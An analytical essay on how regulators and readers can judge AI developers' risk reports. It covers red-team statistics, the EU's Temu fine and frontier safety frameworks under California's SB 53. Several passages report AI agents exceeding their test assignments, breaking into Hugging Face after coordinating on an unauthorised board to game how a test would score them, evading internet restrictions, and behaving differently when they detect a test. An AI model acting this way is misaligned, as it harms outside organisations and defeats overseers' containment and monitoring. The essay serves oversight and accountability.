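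Suppose real attackers make 10,000 attempts a year. At a success rate of 1 per cent, about 100 would succeed. To lower the bound to one expected success a year, the developer would need to show a rate of no more than 1 in 10,000, which would take about 30,000 test attempts with no successes.

The figure of 100 is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which describes how drug regulators use the rule, notes that the rule can make a side effect nobody has observed look more frequent than it is. But the test cannot rule out rates well below the limit. A model that gives way once in 1,000 attempts would have about a 74 per cent chance of getting through 300 without a failure, and in the invented example it would help ten attackers a year.

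*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a company research lab, applies this arithmetic to AI testing. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is old, and the harm rates are assumptions, but the conclusion is useful. A few hundred prompts are enough to test for a harm that occurs once in 100 tries, but testing to the same standard for one that occurs once in 100,000 tries takes about 300,000 prompts. Kaur thinks developers facing such rare harms should admit that tests that find no harm cannot certify the model, and should name the other evidence they rely on.

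### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Testers often write prompts as variations on a theme, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the next. Kaur uses a standard correction for this. If the 300 attempts came in groups of ten variations, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would be worth about 158 independent ones. The bound would rise to about 1.9 per cent, or 190 successes a year.

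The problem is worse when a tester adapts each prompt to the model's last reply. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains. If three specialists each made 100 attempts this way, the developer has three trials, and the result is compatible with specialists succeeding in up to 63 per cent of campaigns.

Skilled testers are still a good choice, because a single campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team would break an unsafe model 90 per cent of the time and an acceptable one 10 per cent of the time. If that team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. But if the team would also break 85 per cent of acceptable models, its failure cuts the odds by only a third. A developer can measure how often its testers break unsafe models by setting them on a model it knows to be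 dangerous. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often the testers succeed.

Real attackers aren't independent of one another either. Once somebody publishes a method that works, thousands of people can copy it, so many attacks may succeed at once. Attackers also keep trying, and at a success rate of 1 per cent per attempt, someone who makes 70 independent attempts has about an even chance of getting through. To account for this persistence, Clymer and colleagues propose recording how long each tester takes to get harmful requests answered, then estimating whether the delay would deter real attackers.

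The calculation also assumes that the attempts are representative. Kaur compared two widely used sets of test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But the queries came from ordinary users, and a good attack prompt should look unusual. A comparison with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

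Levy and Perl cite experiments in which minor changes to a prompt's form made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time. If a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, even 30,000 attempts would measure only its behaviour in tests.

So the invented developer's conclusion doesn't follow from its evidence, although it may be true. The developer could narrow the gap with other evidence, for example that most people who get the model's help still fail to carry out an attack, or that its monitoring catches them before they can attack.

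### Signs of thin analysis

A quicker check is the swap test, which means seeing whether a sentence would stay true if it were about a rival developer. "We rate the remaining risk as low" would, so it is boilerplate, while "In an earlier round, 4 of 200 attempts succeeded" would not. The test works best on the sentences that explain why the risk is acceptable. It is less useful for names and dates, which are specific to one developer even in a template, and for accurate descriptions of standard industry tests, which could apply to a rival without being a fault.

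Ratings without criteria are another sign. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded 12 companies' frameworks and often found words such as "severe" and "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. They also gave lower marks for phrases such as "we may consider". Most of the companies use such phrases about important steps like pausing development, so no result could show that they had broken those promises.

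Thin documents also tend to present counts of activity as if they were results. "Our specialists spent 2,000 hours attacking the model" is a measure of effort, but the reader needs to know what the specialists managed to do and how many attempts they made. In nine documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful outcomes and trials.

Even exact numbers need careful reading. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. A reader therefore can't work out what share of the responses were harmful, which is the rate that matters to users.

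A document that reports no unfavourable results should also arouse suspicion. Developers don't fully understand these systems, and a serious attempt to break one will usually find a weakness. If the document reports none, the tests may have been too easy, or the developer may have left the failures out.

### What reading cannot show

A reader cannot see the tests that a developer left out. Suppose a model fails, on average, once in 100 attempts. It has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through a round of 300 attempts without a failure. If the developer runs ten such rounds, the chance that at least one has no failures rises to about 40 per cent. If one does, the developer can truthfully publish only that round, and the report would look the same as if the developer had run one round and passed. Kaur proposes that developers register their tests and decision criteria in advance, so that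 readers can see when a round is missing. Registration would not reveal a hazard that nobody thought to test for.

A reader also cannot tell whether anyone used the document. A date after the launch suggests that nobody did. A changed product plan suggests that someone did, but a developer can write the analysis after making a decision and then present the decision as its result. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their grades, since they scored what companies had written, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. As an example of a company doing less, they cite xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. Their criteria also measure whether a commitment is present, not its quality, so a company can score well with a danger threshold that is far too high.

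### How far reviewers agree

Several groups have written marking schemes for AI safety documents. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria with grades from A to F, and Stelling and colleagues use 65 criteria. A scheme is much less useful if two careful people grade the same document differently.

Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed how two safety experts had graded AI-written objections to two real safety arguments, one for a car's cruise control and one for the Large Hadron Collider. The experts marked each part of an objection as absent, generic or specific, which is close to the swap test. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement ranged from −0.02 to 0.44 across the parts. The lowest score understates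 their agreement, because both experts mostly gave the same two marks and would often have agreed by chance. They still marked that part differently in 33 of 75 objections.

Agreement was better in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), where two assessors scored security measures from 0 to 3. They gave identical scores in 18 of 30 cases and were within one point in 29. They disagreed mainly on measures described in prose with no file or setting to inspect. For example, a document might mention a vulnerability scan without any sign that the software enforced it. After discussion, the ambiguous cases got the lower score.

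The largest of these comparisons comes from environmental assessment in Estonia. For *Quality of environmental impact statements and variability of scrutiny by reviewers* (2010), Kaja Peterson had 24 people independently grade the same impact statement using the European Commission's review guidance. In *Drivers of Effectiveness of Environmental Assessment*, Peterson (2010) reports "large individual variability" in such grades. She also compared 15 individual assessments with five by groups, and the groups were more critical. She suggests that groups notice more because they have a wider range of expertise. That seems likely, although a harsher grade isn't necessarily more accurate.

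None of these reviewers was grading a frontier developer's risk report, and two of the three studies had only two graders each. The studies still suggest that one person's overall grade is a weak basis for rejecting a document. Stelling and colleagues publish the quotation and reasoning behind every score, so others can dispute a particular score. A regulator could do the same when it sends a report back. Two readers can quickly check an objection such as "you give no evidence that the safeguards you tested are the ones your customers get", while "the analysis is superficial" invites an argument about taste.

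## How to check the document against evidence its author did not choose

Close reading can reveal gaps in an argument, but a reviewer needs evidence from outside the document to show that a well-argued estimate is wrong. The European Commission collected such evidence about Temu, a Chinese-owned online marketplace, and then fined the company specifically for the poor quality of its analysis.

### The Temu decision

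The Commission designated Temu under the DSA on 31 May 2024, according to EU Reporter's *Digital Services Act*. Temu filed its first risk assessment at the end of September. On 28 May 2026 the Commission fined Temu €200 million after finding three defects in that assessment. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) summarises the defects.

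- Temu relied on general information about risks in online retail, when it could have used public reports and product tests concerning its own service.
- It seriously underestimated how often consumers in the EU were likely to come across illegal products.
- It did not properly assess how its own design could spread those products, through its recommendation system and a programme that pays influencers commission on sales.

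A careful reader could have found the first and third defects from the document alone, the first by applying the swap test and the third by noticing that the argument was missing a branch. Finding the second, an estimate that was too low, required inspecting the goods.

The Commission had an independent testing organisation buy products, including chargers and baby toys, through mystery shopping. A "very high percentage" of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and a Commission official told Cyprus Mail that some overheated and caught fire. A high percentage of the baby toys posed medium to high risks because they contained illegal levels of chemicals or had detachable parts that could suffocate a child. The Commission also used data from customs and market surveillance authorities, which had found high rates of non-compliance in the same product categories.

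The Commission's announcement omits the exact percentages, the sample sizes and how the testers chose the products. If they picked chargers that looked dangerous, the failure rate for all chargers on Temu would be lower than the one they found. Customs data would have a similar bias if officers mainly open suspicious parcels. But the Commission only needed to show that Temu's estimate was much too low, and other tests supported that conclusion. *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) describes tests by the European consumer organisation BEUC that found harmful chemicals in toys from Temu at up to 240 times the legal limit.

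Refuting a low estimate takes far fewer tests than confirming one. Suppose a marketplace claims that at most 1 in 1,000 of its chargers is dangerous. By the rule of three, it would have to test about 3,000 randomly chosen chargers and find none dangerous to support that claim. But if a regulator buys 100 at random and 3 are dangerous, the claim is very doubtful, because at the claimed rate fewer than one in 6,000 such samples would contain three or more dangerous chargers. A regulator with a modest budget can therefore catch an estimate that is badly wrong, though not one that is slightly wrong.

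Temu disagreed with the decision and called the fine disproportionate. It told Jahangir that the decision concerned its first assessment, not its current systems, which it had since strengthened. Temu may have strengthened its systems, but that doesn't answer the criticism of what it wrote in 2024.

Temu's reply does show how slow the process was. About 20 months passed between the filing and the fine. The Commission had doubts early on and opened proceedings on 31 October 2024, about a month after it received the assessment (European Commission, *Commission opens formal proceedings against Temu under the Digital Services Act*, 2024). It announced its preliminary finding in July 2025 and took another ten months to reach a decision.

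The Commission accepted Temu's plan to correct the breach on 26 October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*, Temu promised to:

- base its risk analysis on its own platform;
- use reliable metrics to check whether its safeguards work;
- assess the limits of its content moderation;
- examine whether its recommendations spread illegal goods;
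- look at how sellers use its features to promote them.

Temu has four months to carry out the plan and must produce an interim assessment covering the six months to 30 November. If the assessment arrives in late February 2027, the Commission will have waited about 29 months for a better version of the document it first received in 2024.

EconoTimes' *EU Gives Temu Four Months to Carry Out Digital Services Act Plan* (2026) points out that accepting a plan is also different from confirming that it worked. Fakti.bg's *EC* adds that an independent auditor must check the implementation, after which the Commission will judge whether the measures reduce the risk to consumers. In a separate case against the social network X, the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, advised that the whole plan was insufficient because its proposed audit measures were. The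 European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan* reports that the Commission considered that opinion and later accepted a plan.

### A bad assessment and a bad response

On 17 November 2026 the European Commission announced another finding against Temu in *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*. This one concerns the duty to reduce risk under Article 35 of the DSA, whereas the May fine concerned the duty to assess it. The finding is preliminary, so Temu can reply before the Commission decides whether to confirm it and impose a second fine.

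The law firm Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that Temu requires sellers to provide test reports for only a very small share of products, and often doesn't check the reports it does require. Its moderators look mainly at listing information and Temu's own terms, and pay less attention to whether the product is safe. When Temu punishes a seller, it acts against a single store, so a trader with several can keep selling through the others.

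The duties to assess risks and to mitigate them need separate tests, as Temu's case shows. Temu itself classed toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk but, on the Commission's preliminary view, didn't give them priority in physical checks. If so, it identified the danger correctly but responded badly, and a better risk assessment would not fix that.

Test purchases can't distinguish between these failures, because a shopper could receive the same dangerous charger whether Temu never noticed the problem or noticed it and did little. An investigator needs the company's internal records of what it knew and did. One failure can also cause the other. Spielwarenmesse's *Commission finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* reports that, in its preliminary finding of July 2025, the Commission suspected that Temu's inaccurate assessment had led to inadequate safeguards.

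The quality of a risk analysis is separate from whether the company acted on it. A reviewer who judged Silicon Valley Bank's stress test by the bank's collapse would blame the analysts who got it right. It is also a mistake to accept a careful risk report as proof that the developer acted on it.

### Government tests of AI models

A regulator can come closest to a test purchase by opening an ordinary customer account and trying to misuse the model. The regulator would get the same version and safeguards as other customers, and the developer wouldn't know which account to treat carefully. If the risk report claims that serious misuse succeeds at most once in 1,000 attempts, a few successes in 100 representative attempts would refute it.

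But a model's dangerous answer, unlike a burning charger, is only one step towards harm, so the regulator would still have to show that the answer would help a real attacker. It would also need skilled testers. The developer might notice the attempts and close the account, although that would be useful evidence that its monitoring works. An ordinary account also gives no access to models the developer uses only internally or hasn't released.

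For those, the tester needs the developer's cooperation or legal power over it. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had such access to GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the institute switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards and ran the model in a simulation. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent of runs.

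From such a result, a reader can learn something the developer might not have thought to measure, or might have preferred to leave out. It doesn't show how often customers would see the behaviour, because their version has the safeguards on. It also depends on access that the company agreed to give. The Commission depends less on the company's agreement because of its new powers under the AI Act, but a model may still behave differently when it detects a test.

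### Information requests

A regulator can also demand the records behind a document. The Commission sent Temu its first formal request on 28 June 2024, four weeks after designating it and three months before Temu filed its risk assessment. It sent a second on 11 October, soon after the filing. The DSA, like the AI Act, lets the Commission fine a company for a misleading reply. If the company ignores a formal decision ordering it to answer, the Commission can impose penalties that grow until it answers.

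Requests like those the Commission first sent to AI developers in August 2026 can reveal evidence that a risk report leaves out. If the Commission asked for the dates and results of every test of a model before launch, a developer that ran ten rounds and published only the one that found no problems would have to list all ten. The dates would show whether the developer set its limit before the test and whether anyone finished the analysis before launch.

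If a regulator asks a developer to "describe your approach to testing", it invites the same general prose that the developer would put in its published framework. A request for the logs of a named test is much harder to answer vaguely. But the regulator has to know that the test exists, or ask broadly enough to cover it, and have staff who can read the logs. The regulator also can't obtain records the developer never made, although their absence is informative if the report relies on them.

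A regulator may not get everything it asks for, even when it inspects a company in person. *European Commission accuses Temu of obstructing foreign subsidies inspection* (Avcioglu, 2026) describes a four-day unannounced visit to Temu's Dublin premises in December 2025, under a different EU law. The Commission's preliminary view is that Temu failed to cooperate with basic requests, including for information about its computer systems and books. Temu (2026) says it complied with every request. Whichever is right, inspectors who have to ask a company where its records are must rely on its answer.

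### Reviewers with inside access

Some developers let outsiders see material that they don't publish. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has reviewed risk reports with this kind of access. In 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, the risk that a model might secretly work against the people using it. METR agreed with the company that the risk was very low but disputed parts of the argument and the evidence. Later readers can use the review to see which parts of the report not to rely on.

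A reviewer with inside access can check that a cited test took place, read the passages a company has redacted for security, and ask for a further test. The terms of access are the main limit on such a review. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI shared the model's reasoning and some background information, but its legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published. That condition may not have kept out anything important, but readers can't tell, which is a problem for a review meant to provide independent evidence.

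Developers have since promised closer access. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

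An evaluator who works inside the company's offices could watch tests as they happen, including the ones the company abandons, and could see whether a bad result delays a launch. This evidence bears more directly than the other sources on whether the document can change a decision. But the pledges are voluntary, and an evaluator who spends months alongside the staff may come to share their assumptions. The arrangement's value depends partly on who chooses and pays the evaluators, whether the company can remove them, and whether they can publish a criticism without its permission.

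Whistleblowers can give a regulator evidence without being asked. An employee may know that a team dropped a test after a bad result, or that managers approved the launch before anyone wrote the risk report. Outsiders would struggle to discover either fact, particularly if they didn't know what to ask for. But a regulator can't count on whistleblowers, because they come forward unpredictably and often suffer considerably for it. An employee may also see only part of the work and misunderstand the rest. A whistleblower's account is therefore most useful as a lead. If an employee describes a missing test, the regulator can demand the records of that test by name.

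### The Hugging Face incident as a test

Later events are another kind of evidence that a document's author didn't choose. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An agent is a model that carries out a multi-step task by itself.) OpenAI and METR both published reports on the incident on 26 August, so readers can compare what OpenAI had written before July with what happened.

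The earlier documents were right about the capability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model can reach the "High" level of dangerous capability for cyber-attacks if it could automate an entire operation against a reasonably well-defended target. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) treated a new model as High in this area for the first time, as a precaution. The precaution looks justified, because five months later OpenAI's agents broke into a real company.

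They were weaker on containment. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying a model at the High level. It also promised safeguards during development for models at "Critical", the next level up, but it declared no model Critical until September 2026. The attack took place during a test, so the main promise about High models seems to have applied too late to prevent it.

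A reader of the framework could have noticed this gap in June. Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to measure the worst it can do, and in a cyber test they tell it to attack. If the model is as capable as the developer believes, the test itself is dangerous, so the safety argument needs a claim about what keeps the model from acting outside the test.

The August reports show how badly that containment failed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test would score them. A developer that looks only for hostile aims when preparing its next safety case could therefore miss agents that do serious damage while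 trying to do well in a test.

According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. A reader should also weigh this delay in detection against any claim by OpenAI that it closely monitored its tests at the time.

Hindsight bias is a serious risk here. After an accident, the sentence that turned out to matter seems obvious, and readers forget the dozens of other gaps that led to nothing. An accident also doesn't prove that the assessment was bad. Suppose 20 developers each correctly estimate a 1 per cent chance of a serious incident in a year, and their risks are independent. The chance that at least one has an incident is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 per cent. Someone who then examines only the unlucky developer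 will probably conclude that it was careless.

A fairer method is to give the earlier document to reviewers who don't know the outcome and ask them to list its weakest claims. If they list containment during tests, the gap was visible at the time. They should also read documents from developers that had no incident. If those have the same gap, luck may explain the difference between the companies, but the gap still needs fixing. The gap was probably not unique to OpenAI. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

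A developer has less excuse for failing to foresee a hazard that has already occurred. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got around a restriction on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, and the consequences seem to have been far smaller than in July. But the company had already published a report on how its agents escaped a test, so any assessment of that training run should have treated escape as a leading hazard.

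## What frontier AI developers have filed and published under the new laws

Large developers publish frameworks and transparency reports under California's SB 53, but very few people outside government can read the Model Reports that developers send to the EU's AI Office or the summaries of internal use that they send to California's Office of Emergency Services.

A developer's public framework, whether thin or impressive, doesn't prove how thorough its confidential analysis is. Outsiders can judge only what developers promise and argue in public. They can't tell whether the AI Office receives better documents than the public does, or whether any official in California has ever questioned a summary.

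The public knows about Model Reports mainly through what developers disclose. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises to consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. One exception applies when it plans to release a more capable model within a month, which could happen fairly often given how quickly the industry releases models. A serious incident can also require an update. July's break-in at Hugging Face may have been such an incident, but the public can't see whether OpenAI revised any report because of it.

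Redaction is a smaller obstacle in the frameworks. SB 53 lets developers remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. But a framework written in general terms contains little that needs removing, and OpenAI and xAI mark no redactions in the frameworks they published in 2026. Omissions are harder to spot than redactions. OpenAI describes its framework as the public summary of a document it wrote for the EU, and readers don't know how much more the EU version contains.

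### What the developers added

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyber-attacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and uses tiers to judge how capable a model is in each area. Anthropic says much of the content grew out of its existing practices under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023. It kept that policy as a separate, voluntary document for practices that may go beyond the law.

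OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets the law, and said its older Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its approach. The new document defines three tiers of capability for each of three risks: cyber-attacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, such as election interference, because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may deal with that better than testing beforehand.

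The tiers are fairly concrete. A model reaches Tier 2 for cyber-attacks if, for example, it gives small organisations substantial help by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. But OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards for a Tier 2 model without specifying them. It also promises not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, but doesn't define those levels.

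Google revised its existing policy and doesn't appear to have written a separate one for the law. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, is based on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. This version adds Tracked Capability Levels, which are meant to catch significant harm earlier. For a model at a critical level, Google promises that a safety case will inform its assessment of the residual risk.

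*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, welcomes the earlier thresholds and a higher security standard that covers insider threats. But the only difference between the tracked and critical levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is that one concerns "significant" harm and the other "severe" harm, and Google doesn't explain how the two differ. The reviewer also complains that the governance section doesn't identify who can block a deployment. Without that information, readers can't tell whether an unfavourable assessment would stop a deployment.

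Google also gives itself considerable discretion over security and misuse risk. It recommends a level of security for models that reach a threshold, but it may decide that its existing security is adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. It may also consider whether equally capable models are already available with few safeguards when it judges whether misuse risk is acceptable. Considering this is reasonable for a single decision, since attackers gain little from a model if they can already use another just as good. But if every developer reasons this way, they will all end up following the standard of the least careful company.

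Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with an Advanced AI Scaling Framework in April. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (Meta, 2026) describes two main additions, a section on loss of control and a Safety & Preparedness Report in which Meta will explain its deployment decisions. Meta promises to include evaluations that fell short. This promise is useful because readers can check it against each report.

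### A claim about Muse Spark

Meta's first such report covers Muse Spark, a model it announced on 8 April. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) concludes that safeguards "reduce catastrophic risks to acceptable levels for release in Meta AI", the company's assistant.

The claim is usefully narrow because it doesn't cover other ways of releasing the model. Otherwise it isn't specific, since any developer could write the same sentence about its own assistant. The report does contain results specific to the model. In a follow-up analysis, Meta found evidence of an effect on the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. It noted that these mostly used publicly available materials, which may have contributed, presumably because a model can recognise a test it has seen in training.

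This result is evidence in Meta's favour because it could have turned out differently and wasn't flattering. But it supports the reliability of Meta's tests, not the claim that the remaining risk is acceptable. To judge that claim, readers need a limit to compare the results against. Meta's announcement describes testing thousands of scenarios and driving the number of successful attacks "as low as possible", but no result could show that Meta had missed that aim.

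Outsiders may be able to check part of this work by repeating the evaluations that use public materials. It is less clear whether the analysis could have changed the launch. Meta states that none of the three affected evaluations concerned dangerous capabilities or launch decisions. That is reassuring about those tests, but it doesn't show what finding would have delayed the release. The report is dated 28 April, 20 days after the announcement, but the date alone doesn't prove that Meta wrote the analysis after the launch decision. Meta was already describing the report's contents on 8 April, so the 28 April version may be a revision.

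### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the coding model it rated "High" for cyber risk. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke OpenAI's own framework, and therefore SB 53. OpenAI disputes the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

The Midas Project argued that when a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group saw no sign that OpenAI had introduced these safeguards before the release.

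OpenAI replied that they were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

That timing weakens OpenAI's defence, because a clarification that appears on launch day is poor evidence of what the company meant when it made the promise. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the original wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI could have done this by amending the framework and publishing its reasons.

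Even if OpenAI read its framework correctly, its defence depends on the claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy. That claim is specific to the model and could change a decision, because the opposite finding would have required more safeguards. The evidence for it is weaker, because OpenAI relied on proxy tests, which measure something related to autonomy, and on the judgement of its own experts. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy directly.

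Outsiders could check the claim against some evidence. According to the Midas Project, an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI therefore needed to explain where the threshold for long-range autonomy was and how far below it GPT-5.3-Codex fell. The earlier model's ranking doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, since a model can lead a ranking and still fall short of a fixed threshold.

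OpenAI also treated uncertainty about cybersecurity differently from uncertainty about autonomy. In the model's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI acknowledges that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level in cybersecurity, but it treated the model as High anyway. For autonomy, it treated the lack of a demonstration as enough to conclude that the safeguards weren't needed. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, even its own reading of the framework would probably have required the safeguards.

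The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July, after the Hugging Face incident, safety experts again questioned whether OpenAI had the required safeguards, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026). The incident doesn't establish what a model released in February could do. In the lawsuit it brought in November, California makes broader allegations about how OpenAI developed and tested its models, so the case may not produce a ruling on the disputed wording.

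The case shows how much enforcement depends on outsiders. Before the law took effect, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, predicted that enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Midas Project needed no inside information for its complaint, which compared a promise in one public document with what OpenAI had disclosed about a model.

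### Why a binding promise invites a vague one

The Midas Project could make that comparison only because OpenAI had promised something fairly specific. If the company had promised "appropriate safeguards", the group would have had to argue about what was appropriate, and OpenAI could have pointed to almost any safeguard it had.

Suppose two developers run the same test, and each finds that its model answers 2 of 30 questions about making biological weapons. The first has promised not to release a model that answers more than 1 in 20, so it must either delay the launch and improve its safeguards or break the law. The second has promised to keep the risk "acceptable", so it can decide that 2 in 30 is acceptable and launch immediately. The first developer has a legal problem that the second avoids, even though the models are equally dangerous and the first developer's promise is more useful.

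The maximum fine in California is small for a company of this size, so fear of the fine alone may not explain much of the company's caution. An official finding that a company broke its safety promises could cost it far more, for example by helping plaintiffs in other lawsuits or worrying business customers. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to question every number in a draft framework, and engineers who want to keep a number may have to argue that it is worth the risk.

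Developers also have some reasons to be specific. Their staff need definite rules to make consistent decisions, and the European Commission can reject reasoning that is too vague to support its conclusion. A very vague framework may also breach SB 53, although a company could argue that a general description of its "approach" is enough.

A developer can also put its definite promises in a policy that the law doesn't require it to follow. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate compliance frameworks, so SB 53's duty to follow a published framework probably doesn't cover their older policies. For example, Anthropic has promised outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions. If that promise appears only in the voluntary policy, Anthropic could skip a review without breaching its compliance framework.

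There is a reasonable case for keeping a company's safety policy separate from its compliance framework. A company may want to announce an ambitious goal before it knows whether it can meet it, and is less likely to announce one if missing it breaks the law. But the company's best promises may then be unenforceable. When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". That protection may not extend to the policy it kept separate. The GovAI reviewer considers the separation unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google's decision to keep a single framework.

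SB 53's ban on misleading statements extends to statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). It would therefore seem to cover a developer's false claim that it is following its separate, voluntary policy. But a developer that openly weakens that policy hasn't made a false statement.

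### The frameworks before and after the law

Stelling and colleagues published grades for companies' voluntary documents in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. Those grades are a baseline for judging whether the law changed anything. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody had yet identified. On loss of control, companies usually described open research questions instead of safeguards. Many also published no log of changes to their documents, so outsiders couldn't easily tell a sensible update from a weaker promise.

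METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also covers 12 developers, but it records which elements their policies contain without assessing their quality. It lists the 2025 versions of Google's and xAI's policies, so, like the grades by Stelling and colleagues, it describes the position before the law. Repeating either exercise on the 2026 documents would give a proper before-and-after comparison.

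xAI, which develops the Grok models, offers a smaller comparison because it published three versions of its framework in less than a year. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated August, was voluntary. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) followed in December and was its first under SB 53. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) replaced that version on 30 June.

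| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of a catastrophic event | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | California's definition: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No figure |
| Restricted biology and chemistry questions that the model may answer | Fewer than 1 in 20 | Fewer than 1 in 20 | No figure |
| Dishonest answers allowed on MASK, a test that pressures models to lie | Fewer than 1 in 2 | Fewer than 1 in 2 | No figure |
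| Named tests of dangerous knowledge or skills | Four | Four | None |
| Steps towards biological and chemical weapons that the model must not help with | Listed | Listed | Mentioned but not listed |
| Harmful manipulation as a main risk | No | No | Yes |
| Full risk assessment at least once a year | Not promised | Not promised | Promised |

xAI's first compulsory version was largely its voluntary one with a new title. The company adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk and added some details about security, monitoring and internal audits, but left both limits unchanged. In this case at least, the law didn't immediately lead to deeper analysis or vaguer promises.

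Neither limit was demanding. If a model answered just under 1 in 20 restricted questions, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting an answer within 14 independent attempts. A model could lie in 49 per cent of the MASK tests and still qualify for release. The biology and chemistry questions were also internal, so outsiders couldn't repeat that test exactly. Still, readers could object that the limits were too high, and a bad enough result would have shown that xAI had broken its promise.

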